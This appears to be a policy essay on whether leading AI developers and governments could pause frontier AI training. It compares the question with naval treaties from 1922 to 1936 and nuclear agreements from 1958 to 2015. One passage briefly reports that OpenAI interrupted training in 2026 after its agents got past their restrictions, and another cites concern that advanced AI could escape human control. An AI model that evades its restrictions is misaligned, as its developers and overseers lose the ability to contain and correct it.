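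In Leicht's assessment, President Trump showed no interest in pacing. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a White House accord on what the president calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The executives who met Trump that day included Musk, Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of Google and Meta (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei was more positive and wrote that the accord encouraged the industry to take steps similar to embedded evaluators.

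The administration talked to Beijing despite its fear of China. Shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit in September, Bessent said the US was open to discussing shared risks (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). The visit produced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In early October, the US was preparing to propose an emergency notification system (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). A hotline doesn't weaken either side's position in the race, which may be why the two governments could agree on it sooner than on any limit to training.

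### Beijing

Chinese officials treated Amodei's September essay as a plan to contain China. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Stan points out that the ministry responded to a chief executive's personal blog post as if it were White House policy. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned that fearmongering and confrontation would hamper efforts to govern AI.

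The charge of containment has a basis in the text. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wants China to cooperate in slowing down while asking Washington to restrict China's access to chips and widen the American lead. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), doubted that any company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Both comments appeared in the state newspaper Global Times, so they reflect the official line rather than the range of Chinese opinion.

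*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher. Liu expected AI to take over the programming work Liu had spent years mastering, but saw no point in holding back because other companies' models would improve anyway. Liu also didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI, and wanted it to be open and cheap. Though DeepSeek is a follower, Liu's reasoning matches that of the leading developers, in that Liu keeps going because others will and thinks the world would be worse off if a particular rival won.

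Singer attributes China's position to current geopolitics and thinks Beijing may reconsider once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual one. In a letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser argues that China is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei called it a "grave danger". The letter cites a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, though the study did not cover political leaders.

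### Whether anyone has stopped alone

No leading developer has carried out a frontier pause, but some have stopped parts of their frontier work for weeks. OpenAI interrupted training twice in 2026 after its agents got past their restrictions, and then shelved a model. According to Amodei, Anthropic delayed pretraining without any such incident, which makes it the clearest case of a leading developer choosing to slow down.

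Amodei thinks American companies lead China by at most six to 12 months, so a six-week delay equals 12 to 23 percent of that lead. It is a larger share of any lead over domestic rivals, because American companies are, according to Amodei, rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic accepted the delay even though OpenAI's newest model was close behind or, on some tests, ahead. The fear of being overtaken therefore does not rule out every unilateral delay, but it may explain why this one was short and why other research went on.

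Some observers doubt that the delay was a sacrifice. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post sharing the announcement on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a model and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a fake delay. Moving 100 specialists to other work is at least a real sacrifice, if the company keeps them there. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the news came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. By then the news could no longer lower the price at which the company sold its shares.

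### Domestic, open-weight and Chinese rivals

Domestic competition appears to discourage Anthropic from delays of up to three months more than Chinese competition does. Amodei would accept a wait of 60 to 90 days under an American law, but adopted only 14 days when acting alone. The law would bind OpenAI and Google but not DeepSeek or Moonshot, so he is willing to wait two or three months while Chinese developers remain free to continue, but not when American developers are free to continue too.

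This is consistent with the rule that democracies can slow down by as much as their lead. In Lifland's simulations, AI that outperforms top experts arrived 3.5 to 5 months later with the longer waiting period, a delay shorter than the lead over China that Amodei describes. A much longer slowdown would exceed that lead, and China would then become the tighter constraint. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic expects tighter chip controls to slow Chinese developers too, and it presents the 14 days as a trial that it might extend.

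Anthropic proposes restraint for its American rivals that would bind everyone, including itself, while its proposals on Chinese rivals would mostly bind only those rivals. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) called chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor within American control that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has urged democracies "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up", and Amodei's November essay supports three bills on chip exports, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

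The companies disagree about how to respond to open-weight rivals. Nvidia defends open weights, while Anthropic wants action against distillation but not a ban on open weights. OpenAI signed the letter in support of open weights even though open models compete with its own. If fear of open-weight catch-up dominated the leading developers' decisions, they would probably campaign against publishing weights, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has openly done so.

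### Profit, antitrust and trust in oneself

A wish to restrain competitors would explain some of Anthropic's proposals just as well as fear of AI would. Chip controls and action against distillation cost the company almost nothing and hurt its cheapest rivals. Axios predicted in June, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Karpf (2026) observed in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it asked everyone to slow down. Support from Altman and Musk doesn't settle the question of motive, since a company that is behind can use a slowdown to catch up.

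Other actions are harder to explain by profit alone. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies worldwide that are majority-owned by Chinese firms, and Chhabra says no other frontier developer goes that far. Anthropic loses paying customers under this policy, and the pretraining delay also meant a sacrifice, in that case of time. Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing. But there is also strong pressure against slowing down. Martin notes that AI stocks fell in the week after the September essay, and that AI investment could reach 2.5 percent of US GDP in 2027, so a slowdown would do economic harm well beyond the AI companies.

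Antitrust law can stop competitors from agreeing to slow down together, which is why Amodei's second step needs government support. Leicht reports that some people think the president could use it to block such an agreement. But a company can slow down alone without its competitors' consent, so antitrust law cannot explain why none has stopped for long. Antitrust law does weaken Johnson's suggestion that companies can simply regulate themselves, because they say they want to slow down together.

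Disbelief in the risk also poorly explains the laboratories' behavior, because their leaders describe the risk in public and in detail. They may instead believe that their rivals would be more dangerous. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, gives an example in which AI goes well with 80 percent probability if one's own company builds it quickly, but only 60 percent if a competitor does. In the inequality for a single leader given earlier, the risk is then 20 percent if the leader continues and 40 percent if it stops, so stopping is not worthwhile whatever the size of the lead, even if it is zero. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei similarly predicts that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing".

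A company that believes it is the safest developer will refuse to stop even if it cares only about safety. The belief is also convenient for the company, and several competitors can hold it at once although at most one can be right. After the incidents of 2026, outsiders have little reason to accept it from any company without evidence. Embedded evaluators could provide some of that evidence, but only for companies that let them in.

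### Critics of the China argument

Bauschard agrees that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", because Amodei does not specify which capabilities China would lead in, by how much or for how long, or how a better model would give China military dominance without the factories, energy and supply chains to use it. Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that advanced AI could escape human control, yet assuming when he discusses China that it would obey the government that built it. Bauschard adds that a growing American lead could itself provoke Beijing, for instance to act against Taiwan before that lead became permanent.

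These objections weaken the claim that any Chinese lead would be disastrous, but they don't show that a lead would be harmless. By Bauschard's own account, a specific advantage, such as cyberattacks that American defences could not detect, would be serious. The critique does show that officials who cite China as a reason not to pause should say which capability they fear losing, because followers are much further behind in some skills than in others.

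Critics on the other side think Amodei concedes too much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump's view of AI as a race to be won. Beijing objected to the plan, which it might have been expected to welcome if Leavy were right. But its objections were largely to the export controls, so its reaction shows only that it disliked the package as a whole. Leavy's charge would be stronger against a slowdown that outlasted the American lead, or one that Congress adopted without the controls.

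## Naval treaties that fixed ratios between powers, 1922 to 1936

Leading powers have sometimes agreed to stop an arms race while they were still ahead. Between 1922 and 1936 the main naval powers signed several treaties, most of which limited each fleet's size relative to the others.

The first of these treaties, the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. It allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, according to the text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). Japan could have 60 percent as much as either leader, and France and Italy a third each. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few exceptions, none of the five powers could start building a capital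 ship for ten years, and after that only to replace one that was 20 years old.

Each power had to disarm its surplus ships within six months and sink them or break them up within 18 months, though it could keep one for target practice. The treaty listed the ships by name. *Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty to limit AI training cites this list among its precedents.

### Why the strongest builder stopped

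In 1921 Britain had the most ships afloat, but the United States had the greatest capacity to build more. The Japanese delegation put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147, 100 and 70.5, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021). American shipyards were already building a new generation of capital ships that could have changed that order. By accepting parity, the United States gave up a lead it expected to gain.

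The United States was not certain to get that lead either. The historian John Maurer explains in *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, published in The National Interest, that President Warren Harding wanted to finish the ships, but Congress voted overwhelmingly for a conference to reduce naval spending. Harding thought an offer to stop building would be useful even if the other powers refused it. If they did, he told a journalist, "then the United States is going to go to it", and he would have had a stronger case for asking Congress to fund the ships. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the American negotiators, didn't believe that Britain or Japan would accept.

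Britain gave up a larger existing margin, but many of its ships were becoming obsolete, and its economy shrank by 9.7 percent in 1921. 1914-1918-online describes the worst outcome for Britain as a continued race in which it might have come third. Parity with the United States was better than that, and the treaty left Britain free to build the cruisers that protected its trade routes. So neither leader gave up a lead it could count on keeping.

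### Why Japan accepted 60 percent

Japanese planners calculated that they needed at least 70 percent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific, close to their own bases. American planners had reached much the same conclusion, so they insisted on 60 percent. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size. Because each navy cared about its strength relative to the other's, no figure between 60 and 70 percent could satisfy both.

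The chief Japanese delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, overruled the naval officers in his delegation and accepted the lower figure. Japan's naval budget had grown from 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of all government spending, and Kato had concluded that Japan could not sustain that growth. JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents* also mentions his wish to cooperate with the United States. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* says Kato saw an advantage in limits that would also shrink the American fleet.

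In return, Kato asked for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, agreed because he thought Congress would never pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime. Without those bases, an American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan early in a war. Maurer concludes that the bargain left Japan dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet.

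Hughes also knew that Japan would settle for less than its negotiators were asking for. The NSA credits a codebreaking office in New York with discovering this.

Japan's capital ship tonnage stayed at 60 percent of the American or British figure even when the negotiators changed the totals. Hughes had proposed scrapping every capital ship still under construction, but Japan wanted to keep the new battleship Mutsu. Under the compromise, Japan kept it and scrapped more of its older tonnage, the United States finished two ships that were over 90 percent complete, and Britain could build two new ones (Naval Gazing, 2018). All three fleets came out larger than Hughes had planned.

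### Cruisers, submarines and aircraft

The 1922 treaty also capped total aircraft carrier tonnage at 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 tons for Japan, again 60 percent of the American and British limit. It limited other warships, such as cruisers, destroyers and submarines, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but a country could build as many of them as it could afford.

Followers had the strongest reason to build in the unrestricted classes. Pen and Sword's *Warships After London* finds that France and Japan in particular used these classes in the 1920s to make up for their inferiority in capital ships. In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to extend the limits to these classes but failed to agree, and France and Italy stayed away. The ships in this new competition were at least cheaper, since the largest permitted cruiser had less than a third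 of the tonnage of the largest permitted battleship.

The treaty did not limit aircraft, and its rules on carriers encouraged experiment. Each power could convert two of the capital ships it was giving up into carriers larger than the normal limit, and it could replace its earliest carriers at any age. The Japanese admiral Isoroku Yamamoto called rapid progress in aviation the navy's most urgent task. He later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, in which Japanese aircraft mainly targeted battleships, which the treaty had limited.

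### The London treaty of 1930

In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan extended the limits to the remaining classes. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gives the tonnages that each could have at the end of 1936:

| Class | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns over 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
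| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

Japan thus got almost exactly the 70 percent it had wanted in 1922, though not in battleships or heavy cruisers. Its position in heavy cruisers was still better than the table shows, because the United States agreed to delay some of its ships. It planned to have 15 heavy cruisers, totalling 150,000 tons, by 1935, and agreed not to complete its other three before 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively. Until the first of those three was completed, Japan's 108,400 tons would be 72 percent of the American total. The treaty expired at the end of 1936, so the share could fall only to about 68 percent while it was in force.

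The battleship ratio stayed the same. The three powers agreed to start no new battleships before 1937 and to retire three American, five British and one Japanese ship. That left 15, 15 and nine, exactly the 5:5:3 ratio Hughes had proposed. They had begun with 18, 22 and ten in 1922, so the number of ships matched the ratio only after the second treaty.

Negotiators took nearly two months to find a formula for Japan, according to Aberystwyth University. British codebreakers intercepted a telegram in which the Japanese Admiralty told its delegates to stand firm. They later intercepted another in which the delegation signalled that it was willing to compromise, so for the second time a leading power could see how far the follower would go.

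France and Italy did not accept the new tonnage limits, so Britain faced the risk that a neighbour would build while it could not. An "escalator clause" let a party exceed its limit if it judged that building by an outsider affected its security, provided it first told the other parties how much it needed and why. The others could then make a proportionate increase, so the clause relaxed the limits without changing the ratio between the parties. For example, if French building had led Britain to add 15,000 tons of destroyers, the United States could have added 15,000 and Japan 10,550.

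In 1936 the powers used this clause to keep old ships. In December, when the treaty had only two weeks left to run, Japan prepared to invoke it for submarines. A record from the Office of the Historian at the US State Department shows that American officials welcomed the move and did not question Japan's right to be the sole judge of its needs.

### Germany's 35 percent

Britain made a separate agreement with Germany in June 1935 that let Germany build up to 35 percent of British naval strength, according to the naval history site Navy General Board. The Treaty of Versailles had kept the German navy very small, but Germany had openly rejected the treaty's military limits that March. Britain was therefore choosing between an agreed limit on German naval growth and no limit.

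Thirty-five percent of Britain's 1922 allowance for capital ships is 183,750 tons, slightly more than France's allowance. A deal that was tolerable for the leader could therefore be worse for another follower, which had no part in it. The German limit was also a share of the British fleet, so it rose whenever that fleet grew. If Britain added 100,000 tons, Germany could add 35,000, which would keep the ratio the same but increase Britain's lead by 65,000 tons.

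Germany renounced the agreement in April 1939, less than four years after signing it.

### Japan's withdrawal and the escalation of 1938

Japanese naval officers who opposed the limits gained influence after 1930 and wanted parity with Britain and the United States. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to end the Washington treaty. One country's notice ended the treaty for everyone, so all five powers were free of the ratios from the end of 1936. Japan also walked out of the conference that was meant to produce a replacement.

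NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* shows that only the United States, France and Britain made the new treaty of March 1936. It limited the size and guns of individual ships. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936), the head of the American delegation regretted that Japan and Italy had not signed and that the treaty did not reduce total tonnage.

The 1936 treaty also had escalator clauses. One raised the limit on battleship guns from 14 inches to 16 if any of the five Washington powers had not ratified the treaty by 1 April 1937. Japan refused to ratify, as expected, but would not say so before the deadline. Britain had to order the guns for its next ships by late 1936, so all five battleships of the King George V class got 14-inch guns. The United States had a later schedule and could still switch to 16-inch guns.

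Another clause let the parties depart from the limits if an outsider built ships that exceeded them. In February 1938, Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told the British Parliament of "persistent and cumulative reports" that Japan was doing so (Hansard, 1938). But Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of oversized Japanese ships. According to a statement held by the Office of the Historian, France had not been able to confirm them either and worried about the consequences of abandoning the limit.

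The three governments solved this by treating Japan's silence as grounds to act. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull proposed a text stating that Japan's refusal to give information left them no choice but to accept the reports. The reports were right and, if anything, understated the size of the new Japanese battleships. British and American officials thought the ships would be at least 43,000 tons, but the Yamato class displaced well over 60,000.

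Britain and the United States then disagreed about the new tonnage limit for battleships. Hull, the US Secretary of State, wanted no upper limit. Britain wanted about 40,000 tons, partly because its home dockyards could not take a much wider ship. In June they settled on 45,000, the lowest figure they could agree on according to Hansard, and Britain said it would not exceed 40,000 for the time being. The escalator clause gave both countries the same right to build larger ships, but the United States was better able to use it because it had more money and larger docks.

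### Whether the ratios helped the follower

Historians disagree about whether the treaties were worth having. 1914-1918-online finds that the Washington agreements greatly reduced the likelihood of war between the great powers in the region. Maurer admires the diplomacy but calls the result only a truce, and argues that Japan gained more from it than its admirals admitted.

There is a fairly strong case that the ratios saved money and gained time on battleships. Neither the United States nor Japan could start a new one between 1922 and 1937. The Japanese finance minister, Takahashi Korekiyo, told parliament that the Washington Conference would let the country cut military spending and keep "a little surplus". Some of the savings went into cruisers and submarines, so the total saving was smaller than the amount saved on battleships.

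The ratios also gave Japanese nationalists a grievance by putting Japan's lower rank in writing, though it is harder to show that this grievance caused the treaties to collapse. In 1930 Japan obtained nearly 70 percent in the smaller classes of ship, and the navy's opposition grew anyway. By then its leaders wanted a larger fleet to support expansion in Asia, and a slightly better ratio would not have satisfied them. Takahashi kept resisting the navy's budgets until rebellious soldiers murdered him in February 1936.

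Congress had turned against the American building programme before the conference met, and it later refused to fund even all the ships the treaties allowed. Japan's real position was therefore better than 60 percent because of American budgets rather than the treaties. American naval officers complained that the treaties had helped Japan by making their own fleet weaker than it could have been, which would be a good objection if the United States would otherwise have built to its full capacity.

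Britain and the United States were willing to fix a ratio when it kept them in first place and the alternative was a naval race they might not fund or might lose. When Japan asked for parity in the mid-1930s, they refused to give up their lead over it, although they knew that refusing would probably end the treaty system.

They could also risk stopping because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide completely. The Washington treaty's replacement rules allowed three years to build a ship, on top of the two years' notice. Japan's first new battleship entered service in December 1941, seven years after it gave notice, and by then the United States had completed two of its own.

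## Nuclear agreements between unequal powers, 1958 to 2015

The closest historical case to a frontier pause is the nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, when the three leading nuclear powers stopped testing but France did not.

### Three years without superpower tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had a large head start. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the three countries between 1953 and 1958. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests unilaterally. In August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three held last-minute tests before talks on a permanent ban began on 31 October. Senior Pentagon officials opposed a halt because they thought the United States needed tests to stay ahead of the Soviet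 Union.

France tested its first bomb in February 1960 and three more before the moratorium ended. The leading nuclear powers did not resume testing in response, and the moratorium lasted 18 months after the first French test. They could wait because a country with only four tests was not going to overtake them soon.

The Soviet Union, the weaker of the two superpowers, broke the moratorium by resuming tests on 1 September 1961. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was under pressure from his military and facing a crisis over West Berlin. By the end of October, the Soviet Union had exploded the largest bomb ever tested, at more than 50 megatons. President John F. Kennedy began underground tests within about two weeks of the first Soviet test but waited until the spring of 1962 to test in the atmosphere. Britain also resumed testing, although Moore found in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing,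 and the Arms Race, 1961–1962* that its government was very reluctant and that its military and atomic scientists did not lobby hard for tests.

The superpowers quickly made up for the tests they had missed. The moratorium prevented roughly 110 tests, assuming testing would have continued at the earlier average of about 39 a year. The United States and the Soviet Union then tested more than 200 weapons in 16 months. The number of tests is a crude measure of progress, but this rebound looks more like the jump that AI Impacts thinks could follow an AI pause than a permanent loss of time.

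### A test ban that left room for the leaders

The negotiators failed to agree on a complete test ban because they disagreed about inspections. American officials at first wanted 20 a year on Soviet territory to tell underground tests from earthquakes. By early 1963 Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but Khrushchev would not go above three. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." A follower may therefore resist inspection even when it isn't cheating, because inspectors would see how far behind it is.

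The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where the parties could detect them without inspectors. The superpowers moved their tests underground and continued to improve their weapons. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had insisted that only an energetic test programme could maintain superiority, and one of their conditions for accepting the treaty was that testing continue.

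France and China refused to join the test ban. Kennedy had wanted it partly to put pressure on China, which had been working on a bomb since the mid-1950s, and the Chinese government saw the talks as directed against it. Kennedy's advisers had also considered military action against the Chinese programme, and he told his negotiator to find out whether the Soviet Union would cooperate, but Khrushchev showed no interest. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and both France and China tested in the atmosphere for years.

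The treaty survived without these two followers because they were far behind and the leaders could still advance. A frontier pause would stop the leaders from advancing, so it would be harder to sustain with a determined follower outside it.

### SALT I froze launchers and left warheads free

By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in missile numbers. The SALT I interim agreement, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced it, froze each side's launchers for five years while they negotiated something more complete. Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) reproduces the text and an official commentary, which give these numbers:

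| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers when the agreement was signed | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

Each side could reach the higher submarine figure only by dismantling an older launcher for each new one. At signing, the United States had 1,710 launchers in total and the Soviet Union had 2,358, or 38 percent more.

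The United States accepted the lower number for several reasons. It had no land-based launchers under construction, while the Soviet Union was still building, so the freeze constrained it little and stopped the Soviet advantage in launchers from growing. The agreement did not count bombers, of which the United States had about three times as many. American missiles were also better. Since 1970 the United States had been fitting some of them with several warheads that could each hit a different target, and the Soviet Union had not yet tested such a system. The United States had about 5,700 strategic warheads in 1972 and the Soviet Union about 2,500.

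Article IV of the agreement allowed both sides to modernise their missiles. The United States replaced 550 single-warhead Minuteman missiles with a version that carried three, which added 1,100 warheads without requiring any new silos. Like a compute cap, the launcher limit restricted one input but left each side free to get more out of it.

The Soviet Union used the same freedom to catch up. The agreement forbade converting launchers for light missiles to hold heavy ones, but the delegations never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The Americans could only state that they would treat any missile significantly larger than the biggest existing light one as heavy. From the mid-1970s the Soviet Union replaced many of its light missiles with the SS-19, which was much larger and carried up to six warheads. By 1990 each superpower had just over 10,000 strategic warheads. The American number had roughly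 doubled since 1972, while the Soviet number had quadrupled.

Third countries complicated the freeze, as they had complicated the naval treaties. The Soviet Union declared that it could add submarines if America's NATO allies built more of their own, and the United States rejected the claim.

### Equality in the next treaty

Many American politicians disliked an agreement that allowed the United States fewer missiles than the Soviet Union. In its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), Kissinger's office expected critics to say that nothing had been done to reduce the offensive threats the country faced. When Congress approved the interim agreement that September, it also asked the president, through an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson, to make sure that any future treaty did not limit American strategic forces to lower levels than Soviet ones.

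Later negotiators followed that principle. In 1974 President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, with a lower limit on missiles with multiple warheads. The contents page of the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) lists a separate article for each limit, so the negotiators were trying to control the kind of competition SALT I had left open.

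The SALT II treaty of 1979 kept the ceiling of 2,400 launchers and bombers for each side and would have lowered it to 2,250 by the end of 1981. By the two governments' own counts, the Soviet Union had 2,504 and the United States 2,283, so the lower ceiling would have required the Soviet Union to give up 254 and the United States 33. The treaty also limited how many warheads each type of missile could carry.

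The US Senate never voted on SALT II. President Jimmy Carter asked senators to postpone the vote after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Both sides mostly kept to the limits anyway until 1986, when President Ronald Reagan abandoned them.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes of state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, made the inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states permanent. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and cannot gain nuclear-weapon status under the treaty by exploding a device later.

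The non-nuclear members got three things in return. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises them access to the technology. Article VI commits all members, including the nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Article III requires non-nuclear members to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). These inspections give each country some assurance that its neighbours are not building bombs, which may have mattered more to a country without a weapons programme than the right to start one.

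The nuclear powers kept their advantage and got fewer new rivals. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. The treaty was not the only reason, since many countries lacked the means or the wish to build a bomb, and the United States protected others through alliances.

The bargain failed with some of the countries that most wanted to catch up. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Most other countries accepted a permanently lower status, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely. They still complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain. When the Security Council debated Iran in 2015, Malaysia's delegate called on the nuclear powers to renew their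 efforts to disarm (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015).

### Keeping Iran a year from a bomb

Iran argued that Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it the right to uranium enrichment, which makes reactor fuel and, if carried further, material for a bomb. Western governments replied that the treaty mentions no such right. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of July 2015 left the legal question open but limited how quickly Iran could produce enough material for a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* puts this breakout time at two to three months before the deal and more than 12 months under it.

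Breakout time depends on how much enrichment remains to be done and how fast a country can do it:

$$\text{breakout time} \approx \frac{\text{enrichment work remaining}}{\text{work done per month}}.$$

The deal cut the number of Iranian centrifuges enriching uranium from about 10,200 to 5,060, all of an old, inefficient model. That alone would have roughly doubled the breakout time to between four and six months. The rest of the increase came mainly from reducing the stockpile of partly enriched uranium, which gives a country a head start toward a bomb. *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2015) reports a cut from about 10,000 kilograms to 300, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. Those 300 kilograms were about a quarter of what Iran would need for one bomb. The centrifuge limit was to last ten years and the stockpile limit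 15.

A year was long enough for other countries to discover a violation and react. A dispute over access to a suspicious site could take up to 24 days, the deal's procedure for settling complaints about 35, and restoring United Nations sanctions another 30, for a total of roughly three months. The one-year estimate did not measure the whole danger, because it assumed that Iran would use its declared sites. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) notes that American officials thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones.

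### Snapback and the American withdrawal

In return for the limits, Iran got relief from sanctions. The Security Council needed a way to restore the sanctions that Russia or China could not veto, so Resolution 2231 included a provision that became known as snapback. If a country in the deal reported a serious violation, the old sanctions would return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep the relief in place. A single permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution.

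Snapback protected the other parties from Iranian violations but gave Iran no equivalent protection. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran's only remedy was to stop complying, and from July 2019 inspectors verified that it was exceeding the limits. By May 2025 American military intelligence estimated that Iran needed "probably less than one week" to produce enough material for a bomb. Snapback takes 30 days, so by then it was too slow to interrupt that production.

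The United States could not restore the 2015 Iran deal's original effect just by rejoining it. State Department officials said that even if Iran had returned to the original limits, its breakout time would have been less than a year, because it had learned to run better centrifuges. A country keeps such knowledge even after it gives up machines and uranium under a deal.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* records that Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August, less than two months before the option expired. Only four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue sanctions relief, and the old resolutions took effect again on 28 September. UN News (2025) reported that Russia had rejected the three European countries' claim that they could use the mechanism.

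The legal mechanism therefore worked as intended, but it did not restore the limits. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. A memorandum signed in June ended more than three months of war, but any economic relief for Iran would depend on a divided Security Council (Arab News, *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal*, 2026). Snapback made sanctions easy to restore but hard to lift again, because a resolution to lift them would face the ordinary veto. In September the IAEA referred Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years, while the Council's sanctions committee was paralysed (Kossaify, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, 2026).

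### Who was ahead and what the leader got

| Agreement | Who was ahead | The gap | What the leader received | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | US over the Soviet Union, both far ahead of France | Open to countries outside | A better image and talks on a ban | Soviet Union resumed in 1961 |
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | The same, with China also behind | Open to countries outside; members could test underground | Less fallout and continued weapons development | Still in force |
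| SALT I, 1972 | US in warheads and bombers, Soviet Union in launchers | Frozen in launchers, open in warheads | No further growth in Soviet launchers | Five-year term ran out in 1977 |
| SALT II, 1979 | US still in warheads, Soviet Union in launchers | Equal ceilings | Formal equality in launchers | US abandoned it in 1986 |
| NPT, 1968 | Five nuclear powers | Permanent in status | Fewer new rivals | Still in force; North Korea left |
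| Iran deal, 2015 | The nuclear powers over Iran | Held at about a year | Warning time and inspections | US left in 2018, then Iran exceeded the limits |

According to the catch-up argument, followers will break or exploit an agreement at the leaders' expense. The Soviet Union in 1961 and North Korea fit that prediction, but the United States left the Iran deal first and abandoned SALT II. A follower considering an AI agreement therefore also has reason to worry that the leader will break it, and might want compensation that the leader cannot withdraw.

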